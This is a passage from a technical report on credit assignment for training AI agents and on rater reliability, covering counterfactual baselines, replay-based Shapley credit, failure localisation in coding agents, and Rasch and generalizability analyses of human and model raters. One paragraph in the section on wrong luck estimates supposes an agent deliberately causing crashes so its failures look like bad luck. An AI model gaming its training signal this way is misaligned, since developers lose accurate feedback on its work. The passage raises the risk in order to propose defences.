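where Gₜ is the reward received from step t onward and Φₜ is a summary of information from the whole attempt, including what happened after step t. They prove that if Φₜ is independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent chose it, the average update stays correct. The average squared advantage is also never larger than with an ordinary baseline, and it is smaller if Φₜ helps to predict the reward.

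Independence matters because a baseline cancels out of the average update only if it doesn't depend on which action the agent took. Suppose the careful repair method succeeds 70% of the time and the quick one 60%, and Φ reveals which method the agent used. The baseline is 0.7 for careful attempts and 0.6 for quick ones, so both methods have an average advantage of zero and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent is trained as if chance decided everything.

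A partial leak can reverse which method training favors. Suppose again that careful attempts crash 30% of the time and quick ones 10%, so the careful method earns 0.49 on average and the quick one 0.54. Let Φ record whether the server crashed. If the agent uses both methods equally, the baseline is 0 after a crash and about 0.64 otherwise. The average advantage is then +0.04 for the careful method and −0.04 for the quick one, so training favors the method that earns less, because the baseline removes the penalty for the crashes that method caused. Developers may want this if users' machines never crash, but they should choose it deliberately.

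CCA learns Φ with several neural networks. One produces the summary from the whole attempt, and another uses the summary to predict the reward. A third predicts the agent's action from the summary, and training penalizes summaries that make the action easier to predict. Mesnard and colleagues also derive a correction that lets Φ depend on the action, provided that Φ doesn't rule out any action the agent could have taken. But the correction reweights the baseline and can add more noise than the extra information removes.

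Their simplest experiment gave the agent a whole number between −10 and 10 and rewarded it for choosing the same number, with random noise added to the reward. The agent then received feedback that combined the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary training did much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. CCA did worse with very little noise than with more, because its summary still contained some information about the action, which led it to attribute some of the agent's own results to chance. Weakening the penalty that enforces the summary's independence from the action made performance far worse.

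A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In each attempt, the apples were randomly worth either 1 or 10 each. Collecting all ten therefore earned 10 or 100, and this variation made the door's contribution hard to detect. Ordinary training with a learned value function took around 3 billion steps before the agent opened the door 80% of the time, while CCA solved the task much sooner. Both methods solved it when apples were always worth 1.

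In a third test, agents worked on up to six tasks at once, switching between them before seeing the results. CCA solved them all in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, ordinary training still failed on the tasks with small rewards, because the larger rewards from other tasks obscured the small ones.

### Replaying an attempt with different choices

If developers can reset the environment, they can test an action's effect by replaying the attempt without it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, pick a random set of steps and replace the agent's actions there with fresh choices, normally from the same policy. The simulator then runs the altered attempt. Let f(Z) be the original reward minus the average reward after replacing the actions in set Z. The credit for action t is

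φₜ = Σ w(Z) × [f(Z with t added) − f(Z)], summed over all sets Z of the other actions

For a set Z containing |Z| of the T actions, the weight w(Z) is |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!. Weighting an action's contributions this way gives its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. It averages the action's contribution over every possible order of replacing the actions.

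Suppose the coding agent succeeds only if it opens the right file and then writes the right fix, and a fresh choice would be right half the time at each step. After a success, replacing either action alone lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.5, and replacing both lowers it to 0.25. Each action's credit is the average of the drop it causes when replaced first (0.5) and when replaced second (0.25), which is 0.375. The two credits add up to the full drop of 0.75. If the agent also reformatted a comment, that action gets no credit, because replacing it never changes the result.

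An attempt with 100 steps has about 10³⁰ such sets, so the algorithm estimates the credits from a random sample. Li and colleagues prove that training on the exact credits has the same best policy and the same average update as training on the original reward. The benefit is less noise. Suppose the reward is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent chooses well. The coin gives the reward a standard deviation of about 50, which hides the effect of the choice. But if both choices face the same coin flip, the difference between their rewards is always 1.

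The algorithm reuses the recorded chance events only where the replay is in the same situation as the original attempt and the agent takes the same action. Everywhere else, the simulator draws new ones. Sakib's back-office simulator could keep more of the original luck because it tied each fault to an event.

Li and colleagues' main test has 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns either 1 or 0, and the actions in between don't affect the reward. On the luck branch, the agent immediately has a 50% chance of getting a similar reward, and its later actions have no effect. An agent that has mastered the final action should choose the skill branch, which is then worth twice as much. The test also adds random noise to the reward at every step. When this noise has a standard deviation of 3 per step, the noise in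 the total reward has a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the skill branch is worth only about 0.5 more than the luck branch.

They trained 50 agents with each method and allowed each agent 3,000 attempts. Without noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better, because the new method estimates credit from a single replay, which adds some noise. With the noise set to 3, the new method succeeded more often than all the others. The basic policy-gradient formula and PPO, a widely used training algorithm, both failed.

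In a related test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all of its 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for the basic formula and 5% for PPO. The new method simulated each attempt twice but needed a quarter as many attempts as PPO, so it used half as much simulation.

The results were less favorable to the new method in a test where every action mattered. The agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting small immediate rewards. The new method was the only one that still worked on sequences longer than ten, but it used 16 replays per attempt, so it had no advantage in the total amount of simulation. It also became less reliable on the longest sequences, because random replacements nearly always broke the chain of correct choices.

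The credit also depends on which policy supplies the replacement actions. Li and colleagues used a small game in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When they compared the agent's actions with random ones, the credit was spread almost evenly. When they compared them with a policy that could already walk to the goal, walking there after unlocking the door earned almost no credit.

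Li and colleagues tested their method only on small simulated problems, as did Dietterich, Mesnard, Pan and their co-authors with their own methods. Li's method also requires an environment that developers can reset, which rules out most live websites.

### Finding where a language-model agent lost the task

Coding agents are easier to replay, because developers can copy their containers. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this to find where failed attempts went wrong. A prefix is everything that has happened in an attempt up to some step t, written hₜ. Its value V(hₜ) is the agent's chance of success if it continues from there with its remaining steps. The loss at each step is

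Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

In a failed attempt, the losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time has 40 points to lose, and the method measures where it loses them:

1. The program re-runs the agent's recorded commands in a fresh container and compares each output with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. If anything else differs, it discards the attempt.
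2. It saves a copy of the container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that.
3. From each copy, the agent continues eight times, and the task's own tests grade the results.
4. Where the success rate drops sharply, the program tests the steps in between and raises the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop.

Shen and colleagues tested an agent built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts at each. The agent solved 77 problems on every attempt and 28 on none. Only 21 had between two and six successes, the range in which the researchers considered a failure informative. They measured 47 failed attempts on those 21 problems, using an average of 331 continuations for each attempt.

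The largest drop in the agent's chance of success usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the attempt. In 35 of the 47 failed attempts, it came no later than the agent's first edit. The action at that point was usually an ordinary read. In one attempt, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none. But in 30 of the 47 failures, no single drop accounted for half of the loss. Searching for one decisive mistake is often misguided because the agent's chances decline gradually.

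The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read the failed attempts and mark the first mistake. The models marked a step in 162 of their 188 answers and found no mistake in the other 26. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 107 of the marked steps, and only seven answers picked the step with the largest loss. The two newest models also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful attempts. A human annotator did little better by this measure, with no drop at five of the ten steps checked. An apparent error may not affect the outcome, and a search that looks harmless can ruin the attempt.

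Shen and colleagues then calculated how often the agent would succeed if it abandoned an attempt and started over with its remaining steps.

| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% |
| At the first mistake marked by a model | 36–41% |
| When a fresh start is measurably better | 57% |

The last figure is somewhat high because it assumes that the agent never abandons an attempt that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, below the predicted 45% but well above the 26% expected from continuing.

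A loss at one step usually reflects both a bad action and bad luck from the environment. Here the losses mostly reflect the agent's choices, because the containers had no network access and the program discarded attempts that didn't replay identically. About a quarter of the attempts failed that check, so the method excludes the cases where changing conditions are most likely to matter. Some of the later losses also came from running out of steps, which ended 31% of the continuations.

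The results are also imprecise. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. A second experiment with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 60 failed attempts gave similar results for the models' answers but smaller gains from restarting.

Neither experiment trained an agent. Training on these measurements would take a lot of compute, because analyzing one failure requires about as many continuations as there are attempts in 41 GRPO groups of eight. Most continuations are shorter than a full attempt, though.

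Cheaper methods for training language-model agents estimate credit without replaying each step. Several build on hindsight credit assignment, a 2019 idea from Harutyunyan and colleagues that compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the result is known. For pass/fail results, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

If the agent uses the careful and quick methods equally often, and the careful one accounts for 53.8% of its successes, the ratio of the careful method's share of successes to its share of uses is 0.538 / 0.5 = 1.08. An exact ratio would measure the action's average effect. But a language-model agent rarely writes the same action twice, so it can't calculate the ratio by counting actions.

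*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes HCAPO, which estimates credit by analyzing the finished attempt. The paper presents HCAPO as the first use of hindsight credit assignment in language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that knowing the result isn't enough to separate luck from what an action caused. It makes a similar point about C3, which estimates what the reward would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. Unless researchers check such estimates against real replays, the answer depends on the chosen default and on the model that predicts the rest of the attempt.

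*TreeHCA* (2026) provides some of that missing evidence. It uses hindsight scores to decide where an attempt should branch, runs alternative continuations from those points, and credits each step according to how its continuations turned out. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) proposes a related approach for agents, called "twin-world credit assignment".

### When the estimate of luck is wrong

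Most of these methods replace a noisy but correct signal with one that depends on a learned estimate of luck. If the estimate is wrong, training may remove part of the reward that the agent deserved. Some errors do little harm. Suppose a regression predicts that heavy network traffic lowers the reward by 20 points when it actually lowers it by 10. Subtracting the wrong amount leaves extra noise, but the agent can't change the traffic, so every action gets the same correction and the average update still points in the right direction.

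Mistaking something the agent caused for luck is more serious, because more data won't correct it. This happened to CCA in the number-matching test with little noise. Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated estimate of luck biases learning. An estimate can also become outdated as the policy changes. For example, crashes may be unrelated to the agent's actions early in training but depend on them once the agent learns to run larger tests.

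An agent might also learn to make its failures look like bad luck. If the baseline falls whenever a crash appears in the log, the agent can reduce its penalty for a failing attempt by causing a crash. It has the same incentive when the training program drops crashed attempts. None of these experiments tested whether agents learn to cause crashes for this reason.

One defense is to use only circumstances that developers know the agent can't affect. Mesnard and colleagues point out that when a StarCraft II agent was trained, the baseline had access to the opponent's private observations, which the agent couldn't see. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be the load other users put on a shared server. Developers can also test that the estimated luck doesn't help predict the agent's action, and replay a sample of attempts to check the estimated credits.

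Another option is to leave the effects of luck in the reward. The basic update is correct on average for the reward it receives, so a learned correction is worthwhile only if the benefit of removing noise outweighs the harm from the bias it adds. In the number-matching test, CCA helped greatly when the reward was very noisy but did harm when the result depended almost entirely on the agent's choice.

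## How much of a rating reflects the rater

Replaying an attempt can show how much each action contributed to the score, but not how much the rater contributed. If one person gives a patch 4 out of 5 and another gives the same patch 2, neither the agent's conduct nor its luck explains the difference. Industrial-organizational psychologists have studied such disagreement for over a century, mostly among supervisors who rate the same employees. AI researchers have recently begun applying the psychologists' methods to the people and language models that rate AI outputs.

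### Severity, halo, central tendency and drift

Suppose three patches deserve 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. A severe rater might give them 1, 3 and 5, and a lenient one 3, 5 and 7. A rater with central tendency avoids both ends of the scale and might give them 3, 4 and 5. A rater's standards can also drift over time, so a patch that would get a 4 in the morning gets a 3 in the afternoon.

Raters who score several qualities separately are subject to the halo effect. Someone who likes a patch's clear comments may also give it high marks for correctness and speed without checking either. The psychologist Edward Thorndike found in 1920 that raters were "unable to analyze out these different aspects of the person's nature" (quoted in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*).

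Group-relative training cancels a rater's severity when one rater scores the whole group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the compression that central tendency causes. Drift matters if the rater scores some of the group's attempts much later than others, or if the baseline comes from old scores. Halo is harder to remove because it raises some scores in the group more than others.

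### How far supervisors agree

The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996). It found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance had an average correlation, or interrater reliability, of .52. Supervisors agreed with their own other ratings more than with each other's, which means they held fairly stable opinions and carelessness can't be the main reason they disagreed.

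In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defended the reliability estimate of .52, which rests on 40 studies and 14,650 employees. They listed other estimates between .45 and .60. They also calculated that, at a reliability of .52, a perfect measure of the performance that supervisors agree on would correlate only √.52 = .72 with one supervisor's ratings.

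*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) tries to separate the causes of the disagreement, using two datasets with about 4,500 managers in total. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves. The manager's actual performance explained 21% of the variance in ratings in one dataset and 25% in the other. Random error explained 11% and 18%. The largest part, 62% and 53%, came from the individual raters' own tendencies, called idiosyncratic rater effects.

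*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman et al., 2010) defines these effects by a pattern in which one rater's scores rise and fall together, but not with other raters' scores. Severity and halo both produce this pattern. The paper cites the average from Scullen's two datasets, 58%, along with an earlier estimate of 72%, and notes that the effects have persisted despite various attempts to reduce them.

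Jackson and colleagues measured more of the possible causes at once, using supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 at other companies. A manager's general performance explained over 27% of the variance in the ratings, and rater-related effects explained over 49%. Separate qualities, such as teamwork or customer focus, explained between 1% and 11%, and never more than about 1% at the manufacturer. The supervisors mostly gave one overall opinion of each manager, even though the forms asked them to rate these qualities separately.

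These figures describe supervisors, who judge months of work they only partly saw. Someone who rates a patch can read all of it, so the percentages don't carry over to AI training. But they are a good reason to measure how much of a reward reflects the rater before treating the reward as a fact about the agent.

### What averaging can and can't remove

If raters' errors are independent, adding raters helps quickly. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single one has reliability r:

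reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .52, as Shen and colleagues calculate, two supervisors reach .68 and three reach .76. By the same formula, five reach .84.

The formula counts all agreement among raters as real performance. Suppose 52% of the variance in ratings is common to all raters, but 12 of those 52 percentage points come from a shared liking for long answers. The table compares the reliability of the average rating with the share of its variance that reflects real performance.

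| Raters averaged | Reliability | Share due to real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | 40% |
| 2 | .68 | 53% |
| 3 | .76 | 59% |
| 5 | .84 | 65% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 77% |

Adding raters averages out their individual errors but doesn't reduce the bias they share. With enough raters, the average becomes perfectly reliable, but nearly a quarter of its variance still comes from the length of the answers. An agent trained on that average would learn to write longer answers.

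### Whether disagreement is always error

The .52 counts as low reliability only if at least one supervisor is mistaken when two give different ratings. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that often neither is. One supervisor may know an employee from meetings with clients, and another from managing deliveries. If the employee is good with clients and bad at logistics, their ratings should differ.

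Murphy and DeShon proposed using generalizability theory, which splits the variance of ratings into parts due to the person being rated, the rater, the question and their combinations. The researcher then decides which parts count as information and which as error. Researchers who use the correlation between two raters instead automatically count everything the raters don't share as error.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones rejected this the same year, writing that interrater reliability "is the only appropriate reliability coefficient" for correcting validity studies. According to Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, Schmidt and his colleagues also called the proposal radical and argued that it confused reliability with validity. Shen and colleagues later made the more practical argument that a company hires people for its own benefit, not for one supervisor's, so it should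 want to predict what its supervisors' ratings have in common, even if each supervisor also sees something real that the others miss.

Jackson and colleagues estimated how much the dispute matters. They borrowed a figure from assessment centers, where candidates perform several staged exercises in front of trained observers. There, between 33.5% and 38.1% of the variance in ratings came from real differences in how people did from one exercise to another. At the manufacturer, 49.7% of the variance in overall scores reflected general performance and 49.9% was rater-related. If 38.1% of the rater-related part is information, reliability becomes

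.497 + .381 × .499 = .69

instead of .50. In the other dataset it rises from .49 to .66. Jackson and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate, because nobody knows whether the proportion from staged exercises applies to ordinary jobs. They suggest an experiment to find out, in which every rater would observe every employee in each of several work settings.

Some evidence comes from raters who watch the same work. Burke, Landis and Burke (2015), in *.80 and Beyond*, proposed a provisional reliability of about .80. Jackson and colleagues explain that this figure comes from fields such as health care and workplace safety, where two raters typically evaluate the same person at the same time. The higher figure fits Murphy and DeShon's argument, but it may also be higher because those raters judge specific behavior on the spot, while ordinary supervisors have to rely on memory.

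If raters disagree because they see different work, two peers should agree with each other more than a peer and a boss do. Mount and colleagues found that they didn't, but Hoffman and colleagues disputed this. Jackson's team, which had earlier analyzed ratings from bosses, peers, subordinates and clients together, found that the type of rater mattered more than the individual rater.

Murphy and DeShon's argument has less force in AI training, where raters usually receive the same output. It still applies in part, because one rater may run a patch while another only reads it. But when raters see the same thing and still disagree, developers have to explain the difference in some other way, such as by severity, carelessness or conflicting ideas of what makes a patch good.

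### Estimating severity and quality together

When different raters score different outputs, the scores mix the raters' severity with the outputs' quality. Educational testers, who need to grade thousands of essays fairly, often separate the two with the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to the human ratings used to evaluate AI systems. The model describes how a rater chooses between two neighboring points on the scale, such as "good" and "fair":

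log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of the higher score and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the lower one. θ is the output's quality, δ is the difficulty of doing well on the aspect under review, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move from the lower score to the higher one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let the thresholds differ between raters, which captures central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit has a very low threshold for leaving the bottom score and a very high one for giving the top score.

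For a pass-or-fail rating, with δ and τ set to zero, the probability of a pass is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − ρ)). Suppose output A has a quality of 1.0 and output B has 0.5. One rater has a severity of +1 and another has −1.

| Who scores the outputs | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe rater scores both | 50% | 38% |
| Lenient rater scores both | 88% | 82% |
| Severe rater scores A, lenient rater scores B | 50% | 82% |

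Either rater, scoring both outputs, would rate A higher on average. Splitting the work between the raters puts B well ahead, although B is worse. Collecting more scores in the same way would only make the wrong order look more certain.

The Rasch model can correct this if both raters scored some of the same outputs. The quality of those outputs is the same for both raters, so a consistent gap in their scores must come from the raters. The program estimates this gap, here 2 units, and adjusts the other scores for it. With the raters' severities removed, A is back at 1.0 and B at 0.5.

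If two raters have no outputs in common, no amount of data from their own ratings can reveal the gap in their severity, because adding 1 to one rater's severity and to the quality of everything that rater scored leaves every probability in the model unchanged. A third rater who shares outputs with both can connect them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend both overlap between raters and several ratings for each output, typically three to five. Multiple ratings alone aren't enough, because two groups of raters who never score the same outputs remain unconnected however many ratings each group provides.

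### What a comparison cancels

Many reward models learn from pairwise choices instead of scores, which removes severity without any estimation. If the same rater judges both outputs, the severity appears on both sides and drops out:

(θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

The cancellation is exact in the pass-or-fail version of the model. Among the cases where a rater passes just one of the two outputs, the probability that it is A is

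e^(θ_A − ρ) / (e^(θ_A − ρ) + e^(θ_B − ρ)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Reward models use this same formula for preferences. With qualities of 1.0 and 0.5, it gives a 62% chance that a rater prefers the better item, whether that rater is severe or lenient.

The halo effect doesn't cancel out, because it depends on the output. Suppose a rater is choosing the more correct of two patches. A is more correct by 0.5, but B has elegant comments that raise the rater's overall impression by 0.8. The difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the rater chooses A only 43% of the time. If most raters like elegant comments, the reward model will learn to count them as correctness. Raters who are influenced by the result or the author's reputation cause the same kind of problem.

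Comparing the same two patches won't resolve real disagreements about quality, since one rater may care most about speed and another about readability. A comparison also doesn't show whether both patches are bad. The derivation assumes that the rater is equally severe with both outputs, and it fails otherwise.

### When adjusting for raters changes the ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the Rasch model on ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarizing news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models, from human writers, and from copying the first three sentences of the article. There were 6,312 ratings, and most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which provided the necessary overlap.

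For 371 summaries with at least two raters, agreement measured by weighted kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. These values understate how well the raters agreed, because most raters gave many 7s and kappa is low when nearly all the scores are the same. For factual accuracy, 68.5% of pairs matched exactly. Still, trained raters did not agree closely even when they read the same text.

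Three raters were mostly severe and three mostly lenient. One of the severe raters also strongly favored the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news source. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of the human writers. One of those two had a lower raw average because severe raters had scored it.

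Some of the differences between sources in the new ranking could come from how the scores were fitted. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a joint Rasch model, so they fitted a separate one for each of the 19 sources, and separate models don't automatically share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Still, it shows that a developer choosing an AI model might pick a different one depending on whether they used raw or adjusted scores.

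### Auditing language models as raters

Language models now do much of this rating, and researchers can test them in ways no human rater would tolerate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) preregistered the main hypotheses, then had 12 models score the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times each and 11 of them score 1,400 American essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points.

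Checking the models' correlation with human scores, a standard test, would have missed these differences in severity, because a correlation doesn't change if a rater takes the same number of points off every essay. All 12 models had correlations between .47 and .56. On the American essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of 11 models was 15% to 33%. The standard deviation is a fairer measure than that gap, since there were 11 models and only two people, and by that measure the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

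Sunkavalli also used generalizability theory to divide the variance of the Brazilian scores. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%, differences in how severely the models scored for 16.7%, and the models' disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%. Another 7.8% came from the same model giving the same essay different scores on repeated scoring, and topics accounted for the rest.

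The table uses these components to estimate roughly how much of the variance in a group's scores would reflect qualities that the models agree on, under different arrangements for group-relative training. It assumes that the attempts in a group are like essays on one topic.

| Who scores the group | Share the models agree on |
|---|---|
| A different model for each attempt | 59% |
| One model scores every attempt | 72% |
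| One model scores every attempt three times | 77% |
| Three models each score every attempt | 88% |

Using one model to rate the whole group removes the differences in severity. Repeating its ratings adds little, because a model rates the same essay almost the same way each time. Adding other models helps more. The percentages would probably be lower in real training, since attempts by one policy tend to differ less than essays by hundreds of students. Any bias that all the models share is also counted as agreement in these percentages.

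Sunkavalli's results confirm that a model can score consistently without scoring accurately. Nine of the 12 models met the usual standard for reliability after scoring an essay once, and the other three met it after scoring it twice. Yet on three of the four sets of American essays, even the best model agreed less closely with one trained human's scores than a second trained human did.

Model raters also drift in severity, mostly when their developers update them. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while a newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite scored them 125 points higher than the older one. If a developer switched between two such versions during training, a baseline learned from the old scores would be wrong by more than a tenth of the scale until it adjusted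 to the new ones.

Some of the remedies require little data. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, and the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100. Calibrating each model on 100 essays with human scores reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160, with most of that benefit coming from the first ten essays. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model failed 56% of all the essays wrongly, judged by the human scores. After calibration it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

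Adding a constant to every score can't fully correct for a model's severity, because severity may depend on the quality of the work. On two of the four sets of American essays, the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which compresses the scale. On another set the pattern was reversed, so developers would have to check it for each task.

The evidence on halo is less clear, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people. A later check, in which both groups scored the same qualities of the same essays, found no good evidence that the models had more. In a further test, asking about each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the cheaper models, from a median correlation of .31 to .16.

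These differences in severity didn't clearly affect which model looked like the best rater. Correcting for them swapped some neighbors in the ranking, but no more than chance could explain, though the test could only have detected large reversals. Severity matters most when the absolute score counts, as with a pass mark, a fixed reward threshold or a mix of raters.

### Changing the instructions or the scale

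A model's severity depends on the instructions it is given. When Sunkavalli reworded the English scoring guide, the models' order from lenient to severe changed considerably, though rewording the Portuguese guide barely changed it. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared two scoring procedures for medical decisions, with 10,368 ratings from each of four models under each procedure. Switching procedures moved the models' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. Because the shift varied so much between models, a severity estimate made under one procedure can't safely be used to correct scores from the other.

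The scale itself may also stop working when models use it. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied nine models using a questionnaire about hateful comments that psychometric researchers had developed with ratings from 11,143 people. The models put nearly 6,000 comments in much the same order as the people had, with a rank correlation of .916. But on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, meaning that a higher answer often didn't require a more hateful comment than the answer below it.

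Ordinary agreement statistics would have hidden this fault as well. On the violence question, the models agreed well with one another (.758 by a common measure), although they weren't using its five answers as an ordered scale. If developers turned those answers into rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, some of the steps would have no clear meaning. Merging answers can help, and the genocide question had already been reduced from five answers to two because people couldn't use all five properly either.

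### Errors that model raters share

Even after correcting for rater severity, models and people may disagree about which outputs are good. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to eight people's and 17 small language models' ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. When only the three human experts and the seven largest language models were included, the rank correlation was .69.

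Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings were from each Rasch model's predictions. Large gaps mean that a summary was hard to rate consistently. The people and the models mostly struggled with different cases (correlation .15), even among experts and larger models (rank correlation .09). The models had the most trouble checking whether a summary matched the facts in the article. By the study's definition, 75% of those judgments were hard for the models and 51% for the people. Judging coherence was easier for the models than for the people. A developer could send the models' hard cases to human raters, but would first have to identify them, and Cong and colleagues could only partly predict them from features of the text.

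Combining several model raters helps less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts if they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written answers. They used 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. On all seven sets with graded scales, the four raters agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one set of assistant replies, their average weighted kappa was .66 with one another and .31 with the labels.

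Noisy human labels or a common difference in severity could also produce that gap, so it doesn't prove the models wrong. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. When Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time; independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive versions of the models repeated the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the effect of passing Jev's least certain cases to a language model. Even with the cutoff chosen in hindsight, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single rater, because the language models were mostly wrong on the same cases.

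## Raters influenced by results and other irrelevant knowledge

Raters can also share an error because they all know the same irrelevant fact, such as whether the work succeeded or who did it. In SIOP's classic workplace example, a supervisor lets an employee's test score influence the employee's performance rating. A psychologist who compares the test with the ratings will conclude that the test predicts performance, even if it doesn't.

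Suppose test scores are unrelated to performance, both have a standard deviation of 1, and supervisors add half of the test score to their ratings. The correlation between test and ratings is then

0.5 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.45

so a worthless test looks useful. Keeping the scores from the supervisors would remove this false correlation. SIOP adds that supervisors' ratings also reflect how much they like an employee and what they expect from the employee's qualifications.

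AI developers could make the same mistake by telling a model rater which agent wrote a patch. A rater that expects the newest agent to be the best will tend to give that agent's patches higher scores.

### Judging a decision by its result

The best-studied irrelevant influence on raters is the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

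Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, successes scored 0.70 higher on average. Many students said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the gap smaller. Of the last eight students, seven said results shouldn't count and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias, including four who believed they had ignored the result.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and raters scored each decision from −30 to +30. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, raters scored his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the sure $200, they scored his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and only 9.3 if it would have won.

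In another experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet the students favored the classmate who switched after a red card and won again. In that case, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less.

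*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. The last column of the table is the gap divided by the standard deviation.

| Who chose the operation | Rating after success | Rating after death | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

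The original effect sizes for these cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but each student had rated both versions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication of the 1988 paper and as a success.

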